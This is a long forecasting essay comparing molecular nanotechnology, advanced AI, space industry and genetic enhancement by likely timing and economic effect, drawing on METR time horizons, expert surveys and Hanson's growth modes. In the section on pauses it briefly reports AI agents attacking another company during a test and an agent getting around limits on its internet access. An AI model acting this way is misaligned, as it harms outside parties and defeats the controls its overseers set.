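DNA and proteins offer another route, which Drexler prefers. Researchers can design strands of DNA that fold into chosen shapes, a method called DNA origami. In 2018 a team in Munich used it to build an arm 25 nanometres long that swings between positions within milliseconds under an electric field. Such structures assemble themselves by the trillion in a test tube, which solves the problem of making enough of them. But they are floppy, and heat shakes them too much for them to position a small molecule to within 0.1 nanometres. Drexler would use soft machines like these to build stiffer ones,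 and those to build stiffer ones still. Jones doubts that anyone knows how to get from soft machines to hard ones, though he can't rule it out.

AI has made proteins much easier to design. Drexler proposed in 1981 that designed proteins could become the first molecular machine tools, but for decades scientists struggled to predict how a new protein would fold. Drexler's essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, first circulated in March 2024, argues that programs such as AlphaFold have removed this obstacle. But a protein that folds as planned is only a component, and Snodin noted in 2022 that nobody had yet used protein structures to position molecules for assembly. Drexler accepts that several more generations of materials and devices must follow.

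### Why nanotechnology dropped out of the rankings

Joy and Kurzweil gave nanotechnology a prominent place between 2000 and 2005, but by 2009 only one of the Edge titles mentioned molecular manufacturing.

The first part of the decline was mainly a loss of attention. No experiment in those years had refuted Drexler. Smalley's early objections mostly addressed a machine that Drexler had not proposed, and the National Academies committee asked for more research. But "nanotechnology" had come to mean materials, and scientists who wanted grants for materials had good reason to avoid association with stories about robots consuming the planet.

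The slow progress since then is evidence, but people disagree about how much weight to give it. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that confusion about feasibility was holding the work back, while Jones thought the main reason was that the science is hard. Both could be right. Snodin guessed that only $10 million to $100 million a year was going to well-directed work, so the idea has never had a serious test. But he pointed out that the first steps have few commercial uses, which will remain a problem even if everyone agrees that the final factory is possible.

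Since 2024 the evidence has moved slightly in Drexler's favour because of better protein design and the CBN experiments, while most attention has gone to AI. Drexler has also changed his priorities. In the 2024 essay he expects AI to determine how fast nanotechnology develops, and he calls physical technologies "secondary". He also thinks more ordinary advances in robotics and automated research would have broadly similar effects. His reason for putting AI first is compatible with thinking that molecular factories will work.

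### A usable milestone

Snodin's thresholds are a good starting point because people could check them by measuring weight, time and cost. The machine should follow data files and make its own weight in products every three days, for at most $1,000 a kilogram. Two more conditions are useful. The products should include hard materials such as diamond or silicon, built to atomic precision, which would rule out a vat of bacteria. The machine should also be able to make all the parts of a second machine, since the largest claims about nanotechnology depend on factories that can build more factories.

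Suppose the chance that this is possible at all is 45 percent, the middle of Snodin's range. If slightly less than half of that probability falls before 2100, the chance of reaching the milestone by then is about 20 percent. This may be too high, because the two extra conditions make the milestone stricter than his definition. For 2040, his estimate of 4 percent is reasonable, and about three-quarters of it depends on transformative AI arriving first.

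## Setting a milestone and a date for advanced AI

Forecasters have published many more dates for advanced AI than for molecular factories or a town on Mars. The dates for AI range from 2026 to after 2100, and much of that spread comes from forecasters answering different questions.

### Four milestones

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that it published in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Their definitions cover two of the four milestones that people most often try to date:

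- An automated coder can take over an AI company's programming. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), this is the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.
- An automated researcher can also choose research questions, run experiments and interpret the results.
- AGI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in it. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.
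- Superintelligence is far better than the best people at nearly all mental work.

An automated coder could arrive years before AGI. Software is easy to test, so a developer can train a model on a huge number of programming problems and mark the answers automatically. To count as AGI for the panel, a system must also beat very good tax lawyers, editors and therapists, and it fails if it falls short in even one occupation.

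### How far the definition moves the date

The panel's forecast dates depended heavily on the milestone. Its median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, but did not expect AGI until 2050.

In July 2026, Metaculus forecast a "weakly general" AI system for August 2028 and the "first general AI system" for October 2032. The weakly general system must pass a written imitation test and play an old video game, among other things. The general system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition would not require.

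Wording can matter even when the meaning barely changes. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. *The road to artificial general intelligence* (2025), from MIT Technology Review Insights, quotes these figures without naming the survey. AI Impacts also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the 50 percent date was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Because they are 69 years apart, we can't use the survey to settle whether AGI is more likely in 2045 or 2060.

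Some forecasts don't define their milestone. The latest State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't explain what would count as AGI (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*), so nobody will be able to score that prediction fairly.

### How METR measures a time horizon

One way to date AI is to measure its progress and extend the trend. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method:

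1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

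p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are. It doesn't mean that the agent works for that long, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon |
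| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from a table METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR corrected an error that had raised some recent values by up to about a fifth. Mythos Preview had the longest horizon METR had published by August, but its horizon at an 80 percent chance of success was only 3 hours and 6 minutes.

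METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Getting from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes seven more doublings. AI would reach that horizon around December 2027 at the fastest of the three rates and around the end of 2029 at the slowest.

### What the trend leaves out

METR lists several limits. Its professionals come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new contractor two hours, and someone who knew the project would often be faster. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark the results, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when it judged their work as a whole. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving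 and the use of ordinary computer programs, where METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

The measurements are also least reliable for long tasks, which matter most. The suite in use since January has 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Its 95 percent range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.8 to 12 hours, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable.

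Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which could have inflated the early part of the fast trend. But this can't explain the growth between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, which was entirely above 30 minutes. The horizon grew about twelvefold between those two models, doubling roughly every 100 days.

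The horizon also depends on how easy the work is to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50 percent horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For the same kind of task, it predicted a 90 percent horizon of hours or days.

METR has since tried to test judgement as well, and published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results matter for an automated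 researcher, which would have to tell good ideas from bad ones without an answer key.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of the METR trend with data OpenAI and Google had released on their internal AI use. The real tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success were far shorter than extrapolated, and at OpenAI their length also grew much more slowly than extrapolated from June to October 2026. This is good evidence that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do two days of ordinary office work. It is weaker evidence about the speed of progress, because employees may give AI messier jobs as it improves, which would hold down its success rate.

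### Turning a trend into a date

Forecasters can use time horizons to predict when an automated coder will arrive only if they know what horizon it requires. The AI Futures Project admits that this is unclear, and that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. Its second update of 2026 therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

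The simple version of the uplift method uses three guesses by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group: AI now makes programmers twice as fast, an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup, and the gain (the speedup factor minus one) doubles every five months. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, that puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

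The present uplift is the least certain input. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study that METR thought was biased downward. Starting from 1.04 requires almost nine doublings and moves the date to early 2030. At the high end, employees of the AI company Anthropic reported an uplift of 4 in April 2026.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they say they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate teams had reached the same answer.

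### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The dates for everything after the automated coder depend on how much AI helps to build better AI. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that number very uncertain. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

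The finding drew very different reactions. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully designs its own successors less than a year away. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by an OpenAI employee, reports that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more sceptical, partly because outsiders can't check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

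METR also warned that the index may overstate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Together with METR's November results on judgement, the study supports an early date for the automated coder much more strongly than an early date for AGI.

### Surveys, forecasting sites and company targets

Survey respondents know how AI works, but that doesn't necessarily make them good at forecasting it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80 percent gives overall chances of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent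 by 2065. The overall 50 percent date is therefore in the late 2050s, several years after the usually quoted 2050.

Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates progress. When the survey opened, the best 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every seven months, the slowest of METR's rates, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030. In late 2025 the panel had predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reported that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, though on only 15 problems.

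Forecasting sites such as Metaculus let anyone make or revise a prediction at any time, so their dates respond quickly to news and can change a lot. According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), the Metaculus median for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020, and by early 2026 it was 2033. Real progress explains part of this change, but a forecast that moved by almost four decades in six years could easily move again.

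The companies' dates are the earliest. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target with no probability attached. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that AGI might come by 2027, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave it about a 50 percent chance by 2030. These leaders know about unreleased systems, but they also need to attract investors and staff.

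| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Halstead | Automated coder | 60 percent by January 2030 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | AI better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
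| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI in every non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

Dates in the table are medians unless a probability or target is given. Harder milestones generally have later dates, but the choice of milestone doesn't explain all the variation. Brendan Halstead of AI Futures thinks that once an automated coder exists, AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work is quite unlikely to take more than five years. The panel's experts evidently expect a much longer gap. Halstead and the panel disagree about how far AI can speed up its own development and how well skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work.

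### From ability to effect

Even if people knew exactly when AGI would arrive, they would not know when it would change society, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own limits on how fast it can happen. An AI product has to prove reliable in real use, which takes time when mistakes are dangerous. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and jobs around it, which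 took about 40 years.

Figures for firms partly support this. The share of American firms that reported using AI in response to a US Census question rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to sources including the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by about 2031, many of them only lightly. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) claims that institutions would take more than a decade to absorb the AI already in use, even if all progress stopped. It also reports that OpenAI's shopping feature had disappointing results in a trial with Walmart, while about half the users of Walmart's app had tried the retailer's own chatbot.

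Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives evidence that forecasts have been too low. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, observes that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer market indicators to the views of people in the industry. Revenue is one such indicator, and it has grown faster than forecast.

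Still, $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, and Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. So far, the evidence is consistent with AI spreading unusually fast from a small base.

AGI may not spread the way earlier tools did. A firm has to reorganise to get much out of a tool that does a tenth of each person's job, but it could take on an AI that does the whole job much as it would a remote contractor. New companies staffed mostly by AI could also take customers from firms that were slow to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and other places where the law requires a responsible person, and weakest for software, where AI use is already heavy. A delay of five to twenty years between AGI and its largest effects seems reasonable, compared with the 36 years between Edison's light bulb and the rise in productivity from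 electricity.

### Pauses and the choice to go slower

People can also decide to delay AI. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its AI agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In September it paused other work on its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

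These pauses caused delays of weeks or months. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, called the latest frontier model. A slowdown by all the leading companies could cause a delay of years. Amodei has called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the idea, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

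Forecasts differ in whether they account for this possibility. The AI Futures Project now gives the dates it would expect if companies went as fast as technically feasible, so its dates should be earlier than what its forecasters actually expect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when its panel would agree that AGI exists, so the answers have to allow for laws, accidents and pauses.

### The milestone and dates to use

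The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is the best of these for comparing AI with the other three technologies. It covers nearly all mental work, limits the cost, and leaves open how large the effects will be. A vote by the panel is a poor test, though, because its members might take years to agree. Independent testers could instead pick 100 non-physical occupations at random, give the AI and 90th-percentile professionals the same work, and have judges compare the results without knowing who produced them.

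The forecasts from the panel's experts imply a chance of slightly more than 20 percent by 2040. A straight line between the two AI Impacts dates gives 36 percent, and the Metaculus median of 2032 implies well over half, even though that question also requires robotics. A reasonable estimate is about 50 percent, with more weight on the forecasts of earlier arrival because the panel underestimated the pace of progress on recent tests. For 2100, about 85 percent is reasonable, slightly above the panel's 80 percent.

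## Measuring size by effect on economic growth

A ranking also needs a measure of how much change each technology would cause if it arrived. Many economists would use output, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, which governments report as gross domestic product (GDP). Historians have roughly estimated output for the distant past, so people can compare a future technology with farming or steam power on the same scale. Robin Hanson used this measure to rank human-level machine intelligence above the strong form of nanotechnology.

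### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three growth modes, by which he means long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant interval. His 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum gives rounded figures.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings |
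| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

If the next change of growth mode followed the same pattern, growth would become 60 to 250 times as fast. In 2008 Hanson estimated that the new doubling time would be between a week and a month, but dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 gives about three weeks to three months. His shorter times fit the model he preferred in 2000, in which the industrial economy is still speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years.

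The date is much less certain. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) thought the change might come within about 50 years. One of his models from 2000 gave possible dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162, depending on which earlier growth mode he used as a guide. His preferred model gave 1976 and 1996, which had both already passed.

All of this relies on two changes of mode, or three if the growth of animal brains counts as an earlier mode. The data are also thin. Hanson took most of his output figures from the economist Brad De Long, who had estimated early output from population figures. For the hunting period, Hanson substituted population guesses, such as ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million people 750,000 years ago. According to Open Philanthropy, he was the first to study output rather than population over such a long period, but most of his series is derived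 from population estimates.

In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* (Cold Takes), Karnofsky points out that continuous acceleration, without separate modes, could have produced the same history. Hanson had tried one curve of that kind, but it missed the data by 10 percent on average, compared with less than 2 percent for his modes, and it reached infinite output in 2004. However, the modes had more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier. In his later summary of the work (December 2000 version), Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" another mode within a century.

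### Why a small sector cannot start a new mode

Hanson's argument about which technology could start a new growth mode doesn't depend on the ancient data. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) reasoned that investors fund the best projects first and continue down the list until the worst one they fund barely pays. If a technology improves only some projects, competitors race to carry those out and spend most of the extra profit on getting there first. Returns across the whole economy rise only if the worst project that gets funded also improves, so a technology that starts a new mode must improve almost everything people invest in.

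Bottlenecks are the other obstacle. Most products need land, energy, machines, several kinds of skilled labour, transport and official approval, and making one of these much cheaper doesn't lower the cost of the rest. Hanson's example, like Dyson's, was nearly free electricity, which would have only a minor effect at first because most of what customers pay for electricity is for delivery.

In 1998 Hanson found it hard to see how any single technology could overcome both obstacles, though he thought all new technologies together might do so in about a century and a half. By 2008 he had a candidate in machines that could do human mental work. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each made up a small part of a rich economy, and he put manufacturing at under 10 percent of US output. He thought radical nanotechnology would only make capital for manufacturing cheaper.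 But wages made up about two thirds of all income in rich countries, and much of the rest paid for labour indirectly, so a machine that could do human mental work would affect nearly everything. Hanson expected it to come from scanning and copying human brains, but the economic argument applies to any machine with the same abilities.

He had made a rougher version of this calculation in a mailing-list post, *Re: No nanotech before AI* (2000), where he put manufacturing at 17 percent of the US economy and income from physical capital at about 20 percent of total income. Multiplying the two gives about 3.5 percent, so making all of manufacturing's physical capital free would be worth about one year of economic growth.

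According to official figures, manufacturing's share fell from about 15 percent in 2000 to about 12 percent in 2008, not from 17 percent to under 10 percent. All of these figures are far below labour's share.

### Two formulas

The factor share of an input, such as labour, is the part of total income paid to it. Sectors also have shares, and the same arithmetic applies to them. The effect of improving an input or sector depends on its share, s, and on how easily people can substitute it for others.

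Economists often assume moderate substitution, using a formula named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas. Each input then keeps the same share of income however cheap it becomes. If an input with share s becomes g times as productive, output rises by a factor of

gˢ

A tenfold improvement in a sector with a share of 0.1 gives a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26. The same improvement in labour, which has a share of two thirds, gives about 4.6.

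The other case is fixed proportions, where every product needs so much of each input and no amount of one can replace another. Suppose an economy spends $100 on inputs and $10 of that goes to one sector. If that sector becomes free, people can spend the $10 on the other inputs and produce 100/90 as much as before. The general limit is

1 ÷ (1 − s)

which is 1.11 for the small sector and 3 for labour. If the input becomes g times as productive instead of free, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/g). A tenfold improvement in labour then gives 2.5. Another tenfold improvement takes the total only to 2.9, because almost everything people still pay for is something else.

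The limit of 3 for labour is generous in assuming that an economy can turn the money it spent on wages into more machines, buildings and land. Even where this is possible, it would take years.

### From one rise to faster growth

At Hanson's 15-year doubling time, a 1.26-fold rise equals about five years of ordinary growth, and a 4.6-fold rise equals about 33. Both are one-time gains, after which the economy would go back to doubling every 15 years.

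A higher growth rate lasts only if the economy can also produce more of its scarcest input. Companies can build machines quickly, but the number of workers grows slowly. If machines earn a third of income and their number doubles while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26 percent under the Cobb–Douglas formula, and each additional machine adds less. If machines can also do the work of people, doubling the machines doubles both inputs and therefore output, some of which can pay for the next doubling.

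The speed of this loop depends on what a machine worker costs:

yearly growth = share of earnings reinvested × yearly earnings ÷ cost of one machine worker

Suppose that each machine worker earns $50,000 a year after power and repairs, and that the owners reinvest half. If each machine costs $500,000, including its share of buildings and tools, the machine workforce grows by 5 percent a year and doubles in about 14 years, hardly faster than the world economy does now. If each costs $50,000, the workforce grows by 50 percent a year and doubles in about 20 months. For the workforce to double every month, a machine would have to earn back its cost in about three weeks. Hanson's next mode therefore requires machines that both match people and cost very little compared with what they produce.

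Hanson expected them to be. He gave three reasons in 2008:

- A company can build a machine much faster than parents and schools can raise a worker, which by itself might double or quadruple the rate of growth.
- The cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so workers made of computers would get cheaper at that pace.
- A faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on improving them, so their cost would fall faster still.

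Machines have taken over human tasks for centuries, and Hanson argued that this made the remaining human tasks more valuable. When factories began to mass-produce cars, machinists and designers earned more, although saddle makers earned less. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models what happens as computers take over more jobs. Wages rise with computer productivity at first, but eventually they can fall as fast as the price of computers. Output would keep growing, so it is a poor guide to how people who live on wages would fare.

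### The four technologies compared

The table applies both formulas to the four technologies.

| Technology | Share affected | Assumed gain | Rise in output, moderate substitution | Rise in output, fixed proportions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI that does all labour | 67% | 10 times | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| AI that does half of labour | 33% | 10 times | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Nanotechnology | 10% | 10 times | 1.26 | 1.10 |
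| Genetic enhancement | 67% | 1.3 times | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| Space industry | 0.55% | 10 times | 1.01 | 1.005 |

As defined here, AGI covers only non-physical work. Hanson's figure of two thirds also includes wages for physical work such as nursing, building and cleaning, so the second row is fairer for AGI without robots. That row is based on the assumption that non-physical work accounts for about half of all labour income.

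Genetic enhancement acts on the same large share as AI, but it can't make a person ten times as productive. The table's figures are based on the assumption that every worker gains 15 IQ points and becomes 30 percent more productive as a result, which is a larger effect than most studies of pay suggest. If only a tenth of workers had the gain, output would rise by about 2 percent, and even that could hardly happen before late this century because enhanced children must first grow up. For the same reason, enhancement can't start the loop that makes growth faster.

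Nanotechnology has a larger effect on growth than genetic enhancement if the formula assumes moderate substitution, but a smaller one if it assumes fixed proportions, because an enormous improvement in a small sector runs into bottlenecks sooner than a modest improvement in all labour. The difference is small in both cases, so timing matters more.

The Space Foundation, an American non-profit, put the world's space economy at $613 billion in 2024, or about 0.55 percent of world output. Nearly all of that comes from satellites, rockets and the services that depend on them, and none yet comes from settlement.

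### Where the share test can go wrong

Shares vary by country and over time. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's output and roughly 16 percent of the world's, so a tenfold improvement in manufacturing would raise output by a factor of 1.8 in China and 1.4 worldwide. The International Labour Organization estimates that labour receives about 52 percent of the world's income, so a tenfold increase in labour would raise output by a factor of 3.3 rather than 4.6, still well above the gain from manufacturing.

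Hanson may also have given nanotechnology too small a share. A factory that could build almost anything would make cheap solar panels, trucks and building parts, which every industry uses. If it made all physical capital ten times as productive, not just the capital in manufacturing, Hanson's figure of 20 percent for physical capital's share of income would give a 1.6-fold rise. This is still less than the 2.2-fold rise from AI that does half of labour.

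New goods are a more serious problem because a share measures current spending, so a technology that doesn't exist yet has a share of zero. Applied in 1900, the test would have put the effect of aircraft and computers on output at zero. The tiny number for space is therefore weak evidence about settlement, and the lack of a profitable export from Mars is better evidence.

GDP also leaves out much of the value of new goods. Nathan Rothschild, who may have been the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that cheap antibiotics would probably cure today. GDP includes the price of the drug but not most of the value of the life it saves. This matters most for genetic engineering, because a treatment that slowed ageing could be worth far more to people than they paid for it.

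Self-copying factories might escape the share limit altogether, because they are already an input that can be manufactured. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages in which AI first directs human workers, then runs robot factories without people, and finally uses nanotechnology to build at a very small scale. By the last stage, physical labour might double in days or weeks.

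But in that account the factories grow so fast because machines have replaced the people in them. If a molecular factory still needed people to design its products, sell them and maintain the roads, those people would limit growth. Making a thousand times as many goods would then raise economic output by little more than the factor of 1.11 in the fixed-proportions case. If the factory needed nobody, it would already include the automated labour that Hanson considered decisive.

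The economic effects of molecular manufacturing are easy to confuse with those of advanced AI. IEET's *Next Big Thing* lists severe economic disruption as a major risk of molecular manufacturing and quotes Hanson in support, but the quoted passage is about machines that can do almost all human tasks, whatever they are made of.

### McKinsey's dollar estimates for 2025

*Disruptive Technologies* (2013), by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, is the best-known attempt to put a dollar value on many technologies at once. It selected twelve from more than 100 candidates and estimated what each might be worth per year in 2025.

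| Technology | Estimated value in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Mobile internet | $3.7 to $10.8 trillion |
| Automation of knowledge work | $5.2 to $6.7 trillion |
| Internet of things | $2.7 to $6.2 trillion |
| Cloud computing | $1.7 to $6.2 trillion |
| Advanced robotics | $1.7 to $4.5 trillion |
| Self-driving vehicles | $0.2 to $1.9 trillion |
| Genomics | $0.7 to $1.6 trillion |
| Energy storage | $0.1 to $0.6 trillion |
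| 3D printing | $0.2 to $0.6 trillion |
| Advanced materials | $0.2 to $0.5 trillion |
| Oil and gas extraction | $0.1 to $0.5 trillion |
| Renewable energy | $0.2 to $0.3 trillion |

For each technology, the study took a few important uses, estimated how many people or firms would adopt them, and multiplied by the money, time or health gained. The totals include consumer surplus, which is the value people get beyond the price they pay, so they are not forecasts of GDP or sales. Most of the figure for genomics came from longer and healthier lives. The estimates do not fully account for the chance of failure, and some uses appear under more than one technology. The study cautions against treating the list as a ranking, though many people have done so.

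The four technologies compared here could appear on the list only in their weak forms. The advanced materials category covers the weak form of nanotechnology, and the authors estimated the economic value of only one use of it, nanomaterials for treating cancer. They left private space flight off the list because they did not expect it to have a large effect by 2025.

McKinsey's estimate for mobile internet has held up reasonably well. GSMA's *The Mobile Economy 2026* (2026) puts the contribution of mobile technologies and services at $7.6 trillion in 2025, or 6.4 percent of world output, which is near the middle of McKinsey's range. But GSMA represents the mobile industry, and its figure measures a contribution to GDP, whereas McKinsey also counted consumer surplus.

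The automation of knowledge work, the item closest to AI, arrived later than McKinsey assumed. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had $100 billion in yearly revenue. Even if their customers had gained ten dollars for every dollar they spent, the total would have been $1 trillion, less than a fifth of McKinsey's lowest figure for 2025. Other companies and older kinds of software add something, but probably not several trillion dollars.

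Self-driving cars were also late, with only a few thousand robotaxis in service worldwide in 2025. McKinsey gave renewable energy its lowest range, yet the International Energy Agency expected about $450 billion of investment in solar power alone in 2025. Investment is a cost, not a benefit, but people rarely spend that much each year on something worth only $300 billion. McKinsey was right to expect large effects from general-purpose information technologies, but its figures were much less useful for ranking those technologies or predicting which technologies would arrive on time.

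### What forecasters expect from AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and about 400 members of the public. Participants spent about eight hours each on their forecasts, between October 2025 and February 2026.

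The survey described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate case, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid case, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. On average, the economists gave the three cases probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent.

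| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Range for the rapid case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

The figures are medians, and the range runs from the typical respondent's 10th percentile to the typical 90th.

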